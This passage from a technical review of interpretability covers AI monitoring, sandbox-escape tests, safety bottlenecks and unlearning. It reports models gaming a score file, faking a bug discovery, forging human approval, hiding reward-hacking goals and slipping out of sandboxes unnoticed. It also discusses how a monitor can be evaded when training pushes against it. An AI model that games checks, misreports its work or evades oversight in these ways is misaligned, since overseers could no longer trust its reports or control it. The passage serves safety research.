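Other cases came from audits of models before release. In one, auditors asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the score file instead of the system. "Realistic" appeared in the J-lens readout in the sentence where the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values. In another case, after failing to find a bug, the model decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared at the comma where it changed its approach, and "fake" appeared at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception.

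A watchlist would have flagged both cases, but the same words can mean very different things. In an audit of Opus 4.5, the auditor returned invented search results about Anthropic, and the readout contained "fake", "fraud" and "injection". The model had correctly recognised that someone was trying to deceive it. In a further Opus 4.6 case, the model had a subordinate agent approve its own action and passed this off as a human's approval. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared again, but they referred to the model's own conduct. Someone would have to read the transcript to tell these cases apart.

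Gurnee and colleagues also tested two models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The first had learned to cheat on coding tests. Its training had three steps: documents describing ways to cheat, reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and safety training that removed some of the resulting misbehaviour. The researchers gave four versions 40 ordinary coding requests, made each answer begin with "I", and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" among the top ten:

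| Version | Deception words at "I" |
|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | Essentially none |
| After reading the documents | Already substantial |
| After reinforcement learning | Stronger |
| After safety training | Weaker, but still present |

Half of these requests mentioned no tests that the model could cheat on, so the readout revealed something that the request and the answer didn't. But the words appeared before reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat. They could be an early sign of a developing tendency, or show only that the model had read many documents about cheating. A monitor that doesn't distinguish these cases will sometimes flag a model that has only read about cheating. No version of the model showed a signal on requests unrelated to coding, so an auditor who didn't try coding tasks would have missed it.

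The second model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the reward models used for training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of its answers, even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". These words never appeared for a baseline model without the hidden goal, and the logit lens showed neither word in the misaligned model.

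These results make the J-lens a promising tool for investigations, but they provide much less evidence about how it would perform as an automatic alarm, because the researchers knew what they had planted, could choose which words to count, and used small comparison sets. Even if none of the baseline's 40 requests in the coding test had triggered an alarm, the false positive rate could still be as high as 7% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, monitoring a million conversations could produce 70,000 false alarms.

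### Descriptions in whole sentences

A natural-language autoencoder can express things that a list of single words cannot. Anthropic researchers introduced the method at scale in May 2026. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe it, one copy of the model turns an activation into a text and a second copy turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for a close match. Reconstruction quality is

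variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)

Before this training, the researchers taught both copies to work with summaries of the text leading up to the activation, which gave a score of 0.3–0.4. Further training raised the score to 0.6–0.8.

The text is by construction a bottleneck between the two copies, but the model under study never passes its own computation through it. A good description therefore shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that the model uses it. The missing 20–40% of variance could also matter, since the J-space part of a concept vector produced most of the vector's effect with a much smaller share of the variance.

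Some of the descriptions were useful in practice. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had wrongly concluded that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. During an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the method also revealed reasoning that the model had not written down about how its answers would be graded.

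The descriptions can also be wrong. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might include a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fit the text's general theme, and that claims which recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. An auditor can use these patterns to judge which claims to trust, but a single alarming sentence is weak evidence.

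The researchers tested the descriptions causally by editing them. They changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time. Nobody knows for certain what a model believes, so they checked descriptions of test awareness by comparing how often they appeared in different settings. These descriptions were more common for evaluation transcripts than for real user traffic, and became less common when the researchers made a test more realistic. An automated auditor with access to the descriptions was better than baseline methods at finding the root cause of misbehaviour in the reward-bias model described above, and could succeed without the model's training data.

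This method takes 200 times as much compute per activation as running the model, so it is better suited to investigating a few suspicious cases than to screening all traffic. It could serve as a second check after a probe or a J-lens watchlist.

### What could bypass the reader

Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim that every sophisticated plan must appear in the J-space. Their two main reasons, both limits described earlier, are that a harmful behaviour might become automatic through practice and that a plan's key concept might have no one-word name.

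The first reason is more worrying for a model in wide use. The ablation results suggest that unfamiliar plans with several silent steps are the most likely to pass through the J-space. If a model games its grader once by working out how the grader functions, that reasoning should be relatively visible. But if training rewards the trick a million times, the model may no longer need to work anything out, and the monitor would then be most likely to miss the behaviour that the model performs most often.

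Other methods cover some of these gaps. A natural-language autoencoder can pick up content outside the J-space, as in Viswanath's experiment. A probe can detect a concept that has no one-word name if the developer has examples of it. An automatic habit still produces actions, which people can look for in the output. But combining methods helps less if they all miss the same cases.

Planted goals may also be easier to find than goals that arise by accident. Jordan Taylor of AISI wrote, as a personal view, that auditors can usually find a hidden goal if someone designed the model to have it and the model is aware of it, but cautioned that today's conditions may be unusually easy. The researchers instilled the coding model's tendency partly through documents that described it. A goal that emerged gradually from rewards might not come with words that describe it.

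### When written reasoning becomes less informative

Developers now rely heavily on a much simpler monitor that reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitoring this reasoning works better than monitoring actions alone, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. OpenAI reported in earlier work that models struggled to control what they wrote in their reasoning, even when told that someone was monitoring it.

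That advantage is shrinking. On December 2, 2026, AISI published its results from testing frontier models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the main figures:

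| Test | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problems solved without written working, by the time a strong student would need | At most about 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to leave the weakest simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alarm | Below 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2) |
| Leaving specified content out of written reasoning when told to | Less able | More able, though still difficult over tens of thousands of words |

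The monitor in the sandbox test saw the model's actions but not its reasoning. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The results on written reasoning come from models that were explicitly told to omit something, so they don't show how often models do this in normal use.

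Models will probably keep getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. OpenAI researchers expect this in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve reasoning without written steps, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. They regard their measures of both abilities as imperfect.

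This makes it more important to monitor the activations. A problem that takes a strong student 40 minutes requires intermediate results. If the model doesn't write them down, it must hold them in its activations, and the J-space experiments suggest that silent multi-step reasoning is the kind most likely to be readable there. But those experiments mostly used two or three simple steps with familiar concepts. Nobody has shown that the J-lens can follow 40 minutes' worth of mathematics, which involves many concepts that have no one-word names. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that the usual practice is still for one frontier model to review another's actions and written reasoning.

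### Training changes what a monitor can read

A monitor can lose accuracy when the developer trains the model further. In *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space*, Mosafer (2026) trained small models to prefer refusals over harmful answers. A model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to refuse, but the number of safety-related words in its J-lens readout at the last token of the prompt no longer distinguished dangerous prompts from safe ones better than chance.

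The training could have made refusal automatic, so that it no longer required representing the danger in words. The model may also have represented the danger with words outside the list, and the J-lens seems less reliable in small models. Whatever the cause, the monitor became less informative as the model's behaviour improved. Developers therefore have to retest a monitor after each round of training.

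Training can also put more safety-relevant content into the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues tried this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They took 10,000 partly finished tasks, interrupted each with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and generated answers based on Anthropic's written principles for its models. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on these answers, then tested it without interrupting it or asking it to reflect.

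The model nonetheless became more honest. One test asked it for a progress report after an agent had fabricated a bug, and another gave it a role with hidden instructions to mislead users. After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were more common in its J-lens readouts. The researchers then removed the directions for such words. The table gives the average dishonesty score from 0 to 1:

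| | Original model | After reflection training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Fabricated bug, directions removed | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Hidden instructions, directions removed | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

On the first test, most of the improvement depended on these directions. On the second, three-quarters of the difference between the two models remained, so most of the improvement must have come from elsewhere. The experiment measured whether ethical words became more common and behaviour improved. It didn't test whether the J-lens became better at detecting the dishonesty that remained, so it doesn't show that the model became easier to monitor.

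Reflection training rewards what the model writes when someone interrupts it. Basing the reward on the readout would be riskier. Suppose a model cheats on 10 tasks out of 100, and "fake" appears in the readout for 9 of them. A developer penalises the model whenever the word appears, until it stops appearing. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may still cheat on 10 tasks while representing the plan in a form that the lens can't read. The readout and the reward would be the same in both cases, so the developer couldn't use them to tell which had happened.

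The same concern applies to written reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that training a model's reasoning directly may make that reasoning less useful for monitoring, though it says the benefits could sometimes justify doing so. Activations leave even more room for evasion, because a model can represent the same concept along many directions, and a J-lens or a probe reads only the directions it was built for.

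Auditors therefore have a strong reason to keep their readouts out of the training reward. If an alarm reveals a problem, the developer can look for its cause, such as a grader that rewards cheating, and fix that instead of training against the alarm. Even choosing the model with the fewest alarms from ten candidates adds a little of the same pressure to evade the lens, because that model might be the most honest one or the one the lens reads least accurately. It also helps to keep a second monitor that plays no part in any training decision, including this choice.

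## Building or training a bottleneck on purpose

Information may be able to bypass each of the candidate bottlenecks found in finished models. A developer can instead try to create a bottleneck, either by adding a module that limits what information passes through or by choosing training data that shapes the routes information takes inside the model. Recent designs make some information much easier to read and control, but in most of them a lot of information can still bypass the bottleneck.

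### Charging the network for information

The variational information bottleneck turns Tishby's principle into a module that a network can train with. An encoder converts an activation into a mean μ and a spread σ for each of several numbers. The module draws each number z at random from a bell curve with that mean and spread, and a decoder converts the draws back into an activation for the later layers. The training objective puts a price on information:

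loss = task loss + β · KL(N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, 1)), summed over all z

The second term is the KL divergence between the encoder's bell curve and a fixed one with mean 0 and spread 1. If the encoder outputs the fixed curve for every input, z is pure noise, the price is 0 and no information gets through. To send information, the encoder has to change the mean or the spread depending on the input, which raises the price. A larger β therefore makes the network send less. (In Tishby's formula, β multiplies the other term, so a larger β keeps more.)

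The penalty for one number is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats, where a nat is 1.44 bits. Suppose the encoder sends one bit by setting μ to 1 or −1, with σ = 0.3. The penalty is then 1.25 nats, or 1.8 bits. A decoder that checks the sign of z would misread the bit about once in 2,300 draws, so the module passes almost exactly one bit. The average penalty is an upper limit on the information that passes.

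The limit depends on the noise. Saxe and colleagues pointed out that the information in a deterministic network with continuous values is typically infinite. A discrete code also limits the information, because a ten-bit code can carry at most ten bits.

### Limiting what moves between image patches

Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, added such modules to ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer that divides an image into patches and gives each patch its own residual stream. Each of its 12 layers has three attention heads, and Murphy put a separate bottleneck on what each of the 36 heads writes to the residual streams. Only attention moves information between patches, so all of that information has to pass through these bottlenecks.

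The unmodified model classified photographs from 100 categories with 78.2% accuracy, and a version without attention reached 69.2%. Changing β produced models with accuracies in between. With about one nat of information for every ten patches, accuracy was 1–2 percentage points higher than without attention, and about one nat per patch added roughly 2 more. Even with β set to 0, the modules lowered accuracy by up to about one point. In the most restricted models, only a small fraction of patches received much information, which makes the remaining communication easier to study.

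The 69.2% also shows that some information reaches the answer without passing through these bottlenecks. The model averages the patches at the end, so each patch can contribute without receiving anything from the others. A monitor on the heads would miss that contribution. Such limits might also hurt a language model much more than they hurt this image classifier, because a language model needs attention to use any earlier word.

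### One bit for refusal

*Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) inserts a module at the midpoint of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The module's encoder reads the activations from the lower half of the model and outputs a discrete code, which consists of a safety bit (1 for a safe prompt, 0 for an unsafe one) and several bits with no assigned meaning. A decoder then combines this code with the lower half's activations and passes the result to the upper half.

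The researchers first froze the original model and trained the encoder to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, using 18,000 of each. A penalty kept each of the other bits about equally likely to be 0 or 1. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder and the upper half of the model on 9,000 harmless prompts, each paired with a helpful answer when the safety bit was 1 and a stock refusal when it was 0. Since the prompt was the same in both cases, only the safety bit indicated which answer to give.

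The resulting switch works well. The researchers tested it on XSTest, a benchmark whose safe prompts deliberately resemble unsafe ones:

| | Answers safe prompts | Refuses unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Safety bit set to 1 by hand | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Safety bit set to 0 by hand | 0% | 100% |
| Safety bit set by the encoder | 32.8% | 99.5% |

The encoder makes the model refuse far too many safe prompts in XSTest, such as a request to explain how to "kill a Python process". The safe and unsafe training prompts came from different datasets, so the encoder may have learned differences in style as well as harmfulness. That would explain why it separated safe from unsafe prompts almost perfectly when new prompts came from the same datasets, but did badly on XSTest.

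The attack success rate of 0–0.7% that Feng and colleagues report covers only two of their three benchmarks. On the third, AdversarialQA, the rate averaged 6.4%, and it reached 20.4% when the attack added a suffix to the prompt. The average across all three was about 2.2%, compared with 24.1% for the original model and 16.6% for a version fine-tuned only on helpful answers.

These rates are weak evidence that the bottleneck itself helps. The model refuses everything when the safety bit is 0, so its resistance to attacks depends mainly on the encoder's accuracy. A separate classifier that blocks the same prompts would do about as well. Refusing more prompts can also lower the attack success rate, and this model refused two-thirds of the safe prompts on XSTest.

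### What goes around the safety bit

According to Feng and colleagues, the other bits let the meaning needed for an answer pass through the module. But when the model is in use, the system draws these bits at random, independently of the prompt, so they carry no information about it. When the researchers changed only the random bits, ten runs gave nine different sets of health tips but always the same answer about the capital of France, so the bits seem to affect the wording and not the facts.

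The content of the prompt must therefore reach the upper half through the lower half's activations, which the decoder also receives. These activations can carry information about harm too. With the safety bit set to 1, the model still refused 39% of the unsafe prompts but answered 95% of the safe ones, so the upper half can evidently distinguish many unsafe prompts from safe ones without the bit.

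By the five tests from the start of the report, the safety bit is narrow and readable, and setting it to 0 is sufficient for refusal. But it isn't necessary for refusal, and most information bypasses it, so it works more like a switch than a bottleneck. A monitor that reads the bit gets the encoder's classification of the request, but not what the upper half computes about the request.

Passing the content through the code as well would require a very large vector in this design, because the module turns n bits into a vector of 2ⁿ values. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits, so the vector would need 131,072 values at each position.

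Even without that, adding the module lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 36.1% to 24.0%, and lowered its scores on two of the three other benchmarks by about 4.5 points. The version fine-tuned on helpful answers without the module scored 33.6% on GSM8K, so the training data explains only a small part of the loss. Feng and colleagues expect more varied data to help, but they tested only this one model and don't know how the method scales. Anyone who controls the model's internals can also set the bit to 1, which limits the module's resistance to tampering.

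### Models built from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts people have chosen, then predicts the answer from that list alone. For a photograph of a bird, the list might include wing colour and beak shape. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. If the model gets a concept wrong, a person can correct it and see how the answer changes. *From Found to Designed* (2026) notes that the approach started with images and tables, and that researchers have only recently begun building concepts into the core structure of language models.

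The strict version loses any information that the list of concepts leaves out, so accuracy often suffers, as *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Some designs add an unlabelled side channel for the remaining information and train it to exclude information about the listed concepts. This can restore accuracy, but it also gives information a way to bypass the listed concepts.

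The largest language model of this kind appears to be Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, presented in August. After its last transformer layer, a module splits the activation h into three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The first part is a weighted sum of directions from a library of over 33,000 concepts that the developers named in advance. The second uses about three times as many directions, which the model learned without labels. The final version limits each position to 32 known and 128 unknown concepts. Since the output step is linear, each candidate word's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts.

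The residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so the three parts always add up to the original activation. In the finished model, the module therefore makes information easier to read without limiting how much passes through. During training, the researchers randomly dropped the residual, raising the rate from 10% to 30%, so that the model would rely on it less. They didn't remove it entirely because tests on a smaller model showed that doing so reduced capability too much.

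They report that concepts account for 87.6% of the output scores, on this measure:

concept share = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

This figure includes the unknown concepts, which have no human labels. It also ignores whether a contribution is positive or negative. If the known concepts add 10 to a word's score, the unknown ones subtract 9 and the residual adds 1, the concept share is 95%, even though the residual provides half of the final score of 2. Oskin's component counts, described earlier, showed how much this cancellation can matter.

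The module's position also limits its use for monitoring. It shows which concepts contribute directly to the next word, but it comes after the transformer layers that do the silent reasoning. For the question about the animal that spins webs, those layers could work out "spider" and pass only "eight" to the module.

It is hard to judge how much the module reduces capability at this size. In controlled comparisons of smaller models, adding the module only slightly changed how the loss fell with more compute. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those models used roughly 2 to 16 times as much training compute, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the module from the effect of less training.

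Built-in directions also didn't by themselves make the model easy to steer. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts tested never activated, however strongly the researchers injected their directions. The researchers then added short phases that trained the model to respond to injections. In a trial run, these phases raised a combined score for expressing the concept and writing fluently from 1.09 to 1.19 out of 2. The final model scored 1.15, about the same as the pretrained model scored when the researchers described the concept in the prompt instead (1.16).

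### When a label hides other information

Leakage occurs when a unit labelled with one concept also carries other information. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" unit that also encodes gender. The model could still correctly predict how editing the unit would change the output, but a person who read only the label would miss the gender information.

Exact activation values make it easy for a unit to carry information beyond its label. Suppose the "sports" unit has a value of 0.90 for texts about men's sport and 0.95 for texts about women's sport. Both values clearly mean "sports", and the penalty for missing the label differs by only about 0.05 nats. But later steps can use the difference to predict pronouns, so training may reward it. A monitor that scans for suspicious concepts would detect only "sports" and miss the information about gender.

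One countermeasure to leakage is teacher forcing, which replaces the model's predicted concept values with the true labels during part of training. Later parts of the model then can't rely on extra information in the predicted values. In Steerling-8B, the replacement rate for known concepts fell from 100% to 50% during pretraining and reached 0% by the end of the next phase. The model eventually has to work without labels, but removing them also removes this protection.

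The researchers also penalised covariance between the known and unknown parts so that the two would hold different information. This covariance rose sharply in the last third of pretraining, when the model saw heavily masked text and had fewer true labels. Further training lowered the measure from 1.91 to 1.55.

Low covariance doesn't guarantee that the parts are independent. For example, if a known value is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and an unknown value is its square, their covariance is zero even though the known value determines the unknown one. Low covariance also doesn't rule out leakage, since the "sports" unit could encode gender without overlapping with any unknown concept. None of the study's four main interpretability measures tests directly for leakage. A better test would be to train probes to read other properties from a unit's exact value.

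Rounding each unit to 0 or 1 prevents the leak in the "sports" example. But a binary unit can still track something other than its label, and many such units together can encode almost anything. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* also covers codebook features, which replace activations with entries from a discrete list that the model learns without labels. This avoids misleading labels, but people have to work out afterwards what each entry means.

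### The order of pretraining tasks

Developers may also be able to influence a model's routes without adding a module. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, 2026) trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last token of a short string. Four examples in the prompt indicated which task applied. Some models saw the two tasks equally often throughout training, while others started with 90% copy-last examples and gradually moved to an even mix.

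All 100 models with the uneven start learned to solve new examples, compared with only 22 of the 100 balanced ones. Among the models that succeeded, the researchers ablated the second layer's attention block and measured accuracy:

| Training order | Copy first | Copy last |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced throughout | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| Mostly copy-last at the start | 2.1% | 99.1% |

The balanced models used this attention block for both tasks, while the others could copy the last token without it. Activation patching gave similar results. In the balanced models, restoring one input to the attention block fully recovered performance on both tasks. In the others, copy-last recovered mainly through the second layer's MLP block and copy-first mainly through that layer's attention block, though the other block also contributed somewhat to each task.

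The researchers then trained the models to refuse one of the tasks. The balanced models also started refusing the other one, especially early in this training, while the models with separate routes mostly kept performing it. A shared bottleneck could let a monitor cover both tasks in one place, but it makes suppressing only one of them harder. Separate routes are better for selective removal, and so is training that confines knowledge to removable parameters.

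Bruijns and colleagues found a related effect in an artificial language with rules, such as that anyone named Bob must be a builder. Models that first saw mostly rule-following sentences relied more on first-layer attention to the word that triggers a rule. After all the models had trained further on rule-following sentences alone, those that had started with mostly such sentences were less likely to break a rule when a prompt tested it directly. In free writing, models from both training orders rarely broke the rules, so ordinary samples wouldn't have revealed the difference. It is unclear whether training order has similar effects in large models, which learn many overlapping tasks at once.

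### Training what the model would say

Counterfactual reflection training, described in the monitoring section, tries to change what an existing bottleneck contains. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents it as a test of the J-space account. If silent reasoning uses directions for words the model might say, then training the model to reflect honestly when interrupted should also change how it reasons without interruption. The model saw Anthropic's principles while generating the reflections, but the researchers removed the principles from the training examples, so the model had to learn to bring them up unprompted.

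Ablating the directions for a list of words related to ethics and reflection undid most of the improvement in reports about a fabricated bug but only part of it in role-plays with hidden instructions to mislead users, so the role-play results support this account less clearly. The rest of the role-play improvement may depend on words outside the list or on changes the J-lens doesn't detect.

A small independent test of reflection training found a serious side effect. In *Inoculate or reflect*, a version of Qwen3-8B agreed with users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems 52% of the time. Reflection training reduced this to 1.8%, but the model then disputed correct answers 54% of the time, compared with 13% for the untrained model. It had partly learned to disagree instead of checking the answer. Anthropic's two benchmarks couldn't have revealed a similar problem, because every case contained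 something the model should disclose, either a fabrication or a hidden instruction.

The researchers could also partly bring back the habit of agreeing by adding the instruction "Always agree with the user", which raised the model's rate of agreeing with wrong answers in that test from 0% to 37%. They compared this with inoculation prompting, which explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and drops the request afterwards. The same added instruction raised that model's rate from 12% to 97%. The experiment used one model and one training run, but it suggests that reflection training made the habit harder to bring back without removing it.

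## Removing knowledge where the model looks it up

Developers may want to release a model that lacks certain knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems or modify viruses. Removing knowledge or abilities from a trained model is called unlearning. If the model retrieves a fact at one place, changing that place should remove the fact without affecting anything else. This works fairly well for some individual facts, but broad subjects such as virology are much harder to remove.

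### Hiding an answer and removing its source

An unlearning method can stop a model from giving an answer without removing the information behind it. In one example from *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), a model was trained to forget which genre an author writes in, using questions in Hindi written with Latin letters. For a question in that form, the likelihood of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. For the same question in Hindi's own script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955, so the model still had the fact.

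Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer, θ the model's weights after ordinary training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the fact if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Even a perfect analysis of the weights would then reveal nothing about the year. A model trained to always pick the wrong year doesn't meet this definition, because anyone who knows about the training can work out the right one. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from more general knowledge. Since nobody can compute this quantity for a real language model, researchers test for removal by trying to recover the fact.

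### Lookup and extraction

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) divides the factual recall described earlier into fact lookup, which early MLP blocks perform, and attribute extraction, which later components perform. Suppose a sentence completion and a multiple-choice question use the same lookup but different extraction components. Disabling the extraction components for the completion would not affect the multiple-choice answer, while changing the lookup would affect both.

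They located the lookup layers in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes at every layer and chose the MLP blocks where probe accuracy rose steeply, roughly layers 2 to 8. CounterFact, a set of more varied facts, had too many possible answers for a probe, so they worked backwards from the output. They used patching to find the components that affect the answer directly, and then the MLP blocks that act through those components.

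Methods that measure only the effect on the final answer can miss the lookup layers. Guo and colleagues suggest this happens because extraction components are used for many facts and strongly affect the output, while lookup is spread over several blocks. On CounterFact, attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching, selected 60% of the parameters in the extraction MLP blocks but only 9% of those in the lookup blocks. Causal tracing was less biased, selecting 30% in the extraction blocks and 36% in the lookup blocks.

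The researchers then fine-tuned only the selected components. In one test, the model had to forget the sport of every basketball player in the dataset:

| Components trained | Right answer when completing a sentence | Right answer in multiple choice | General knowledge (MMLU test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLP blocks | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
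| Chosen by attribution patching | 0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| All MLP blocks | 0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Attribution patching produced a model that never completed the sentence correctly but still answered 77% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, as we would expect from disabling only one extraction route. The lookup edit worked in both formats, but most of its advantage is over edits at badly chosen places, since training the whole model worked nearly as well. Guessing among the four sports would give 25%, so a score of 11% also suggests that the model was avoiding the answer "basketball". Avoiding it would be enough to pass this test because it was the answer to every forgotten fact.

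In a harder test that avoids this shortcut, the researchers edited the model to assign a random wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports. On multiple-choice questions, the lookup edits produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than edits at the other places. On CounterFact, the lookup edits also carried over best to multiple choice and nearly always to paraphrases, and they did slightly less damage to similar facts than the other edits.

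Probes on the edited models help explain the difference. After edits guided by causal tracing or attribution patching, probes in early layers could still read the original sport for almost all the athletes. The information was still entering the residual stream, where another route could use it. After the lookup edits, much less of it was in the stream. This may also explain the weak link between tracing and editing that Hase and colleagues found, though they measured whether an edit worked at all, not whether it carried over to other formats.

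The relearning results are weaker evidence for lookup edits. Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes. Up to 63% of the facts about the other half returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. But models edited without localization also resisted relearning fairly well. If the percentages are plain accuracies, 20% is below the 33% expected from guessing among the three sports, so the model was probably still repeating its new false answers. For CounterFact, no more than 7% of the facts returned whichever components the researchers had edited, so that test couldn't distinguish the methods.

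### Scrambling a layer on dangerous topics

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) doesn't require knowing where each fact is stored. Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024 together with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, the method picks a layer and trains the model to push its activations on dangerous text towards one fixed random vector, while keeping its activations on ordinary text as they were:

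loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖² on dangerous text + α · average of ‖h − h₀‖² on ordinary text

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's activation there, u is a random vector of length 1, c sets the length of the target, and α sets the balance between the two goals. An adaptive version makes the target's length for each token proportional to the length of the original activation.

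RMU uses the fact that every layer is a cut. If training brought the first term to zero, all dangerous tokens would have the same activation at that layer, and later layers couldn't distinguish one dangerous question from another. Training doesn't get that far, but the scores can come close to the 25% expected from guessing. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) lists the original post-RMU scores as 31.2% for biology and 28.2% for cybersecurity.

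The knowledge stays inaccessible only as long as the earlier layers keep scrambling the activations. The method trains a few layers to treat dangerous text differently and leaves most of the weights that held the knowledge unchanged. Deeb and Roger point out that probes on RMU models fail to read much of the forgotten information, yet jailbreaks can still extract it. A probe can therefore show that information is missing from the activations on a particular prompt, but not that it is missing from the weights.

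### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Relearning is the return of supposedly removed knowledge after a little further training. The simplest test is to retrain the model on the removed facts and count the steps until it answers questions about them correctly. But this retraining itself teaches the model the facts, so it's hard to say how few steps would show that they had been hidden rather than removed.

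Deeb and Roger avoided this by using facts that don't help anyone guess each other, such as the years of unrelated events. They applied unlearning to five groups of 157 questions, retrained the model on four of the groups, and tested it on the fifth. They measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The researchers tested three unlearning methods: RMU, one that raises the model's error on the text to be forgotten, and one that trains the model on wrong answers. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three when general performance had fallen by no more than 5%. As a check, they retrained a model on some randomly generated birthdays and tested it on others it had never seen. It got at most 31% right, so retraining on some facts doesn't teach the model the others.

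The recovery rate never falls to zero, because a model that only guesses still gets about 25% of four-option questions right. If the original model scores 75%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 66%. Measured from the guessing level, the model has recovered 82% of the lost knowledge.

Another experiment shows that unlearning can block an answer after the model has looked it up. The researchers taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays it was supposed to forget fell to 35%, although unlearning had not changed the weights that learned them. Retraining the model on some of these birthdays raised its accuracy on the others to 83%.

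A high recovery rate is strong evidence that the method only hid the facts. A low one is weaker evidence of removal, because a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, and retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that retraining on text with a similar sentence structure to the forgotten text brought back more knowledge than retraining on text about the same topic. Someone could therefore undo unlearning by accident, and removing a topic from later training data wouldn't reliably prevent it.

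### When researchers know where the knowledge is

In an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain which weights hold a fact, so it's hard to tell whether an unlearning method failed because it changed the wrong ones. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) controlled where the facts were stored. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, who were divided into groups. Training on a group's details could update only the weights assigned to that group, a random 5% sample of most of the model's weights.

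They then applied three existing unlearning methods and measured whether the weights that changed were the ones that held the details. They scored this with AUROC, the measure used earlier for probes, where 0.5 is chance. The best of the three, SimNPO, scored 0.515 for email addresses in the smaller model, even though it had almost stopped the model from giving the addresses. A simple method that was given the locations of the right weights scored 0.915.

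To test robustness, Boglioni and colleagues retrained each model on other people's details and then tried 200 times per person to extract the forgotten details. The method that was given the right weights to target leaked the fewest email addresses. But SimNPO was just as robust for phone numbers and driver's licences, so precise targeting isn't always necessary.

The experiment also provided one method with information that nobody has about an ordinary model. Locating the weights before unlearning may not be enough either. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns that the important components can change as training changes the parameters.

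### Making knowledge local during training

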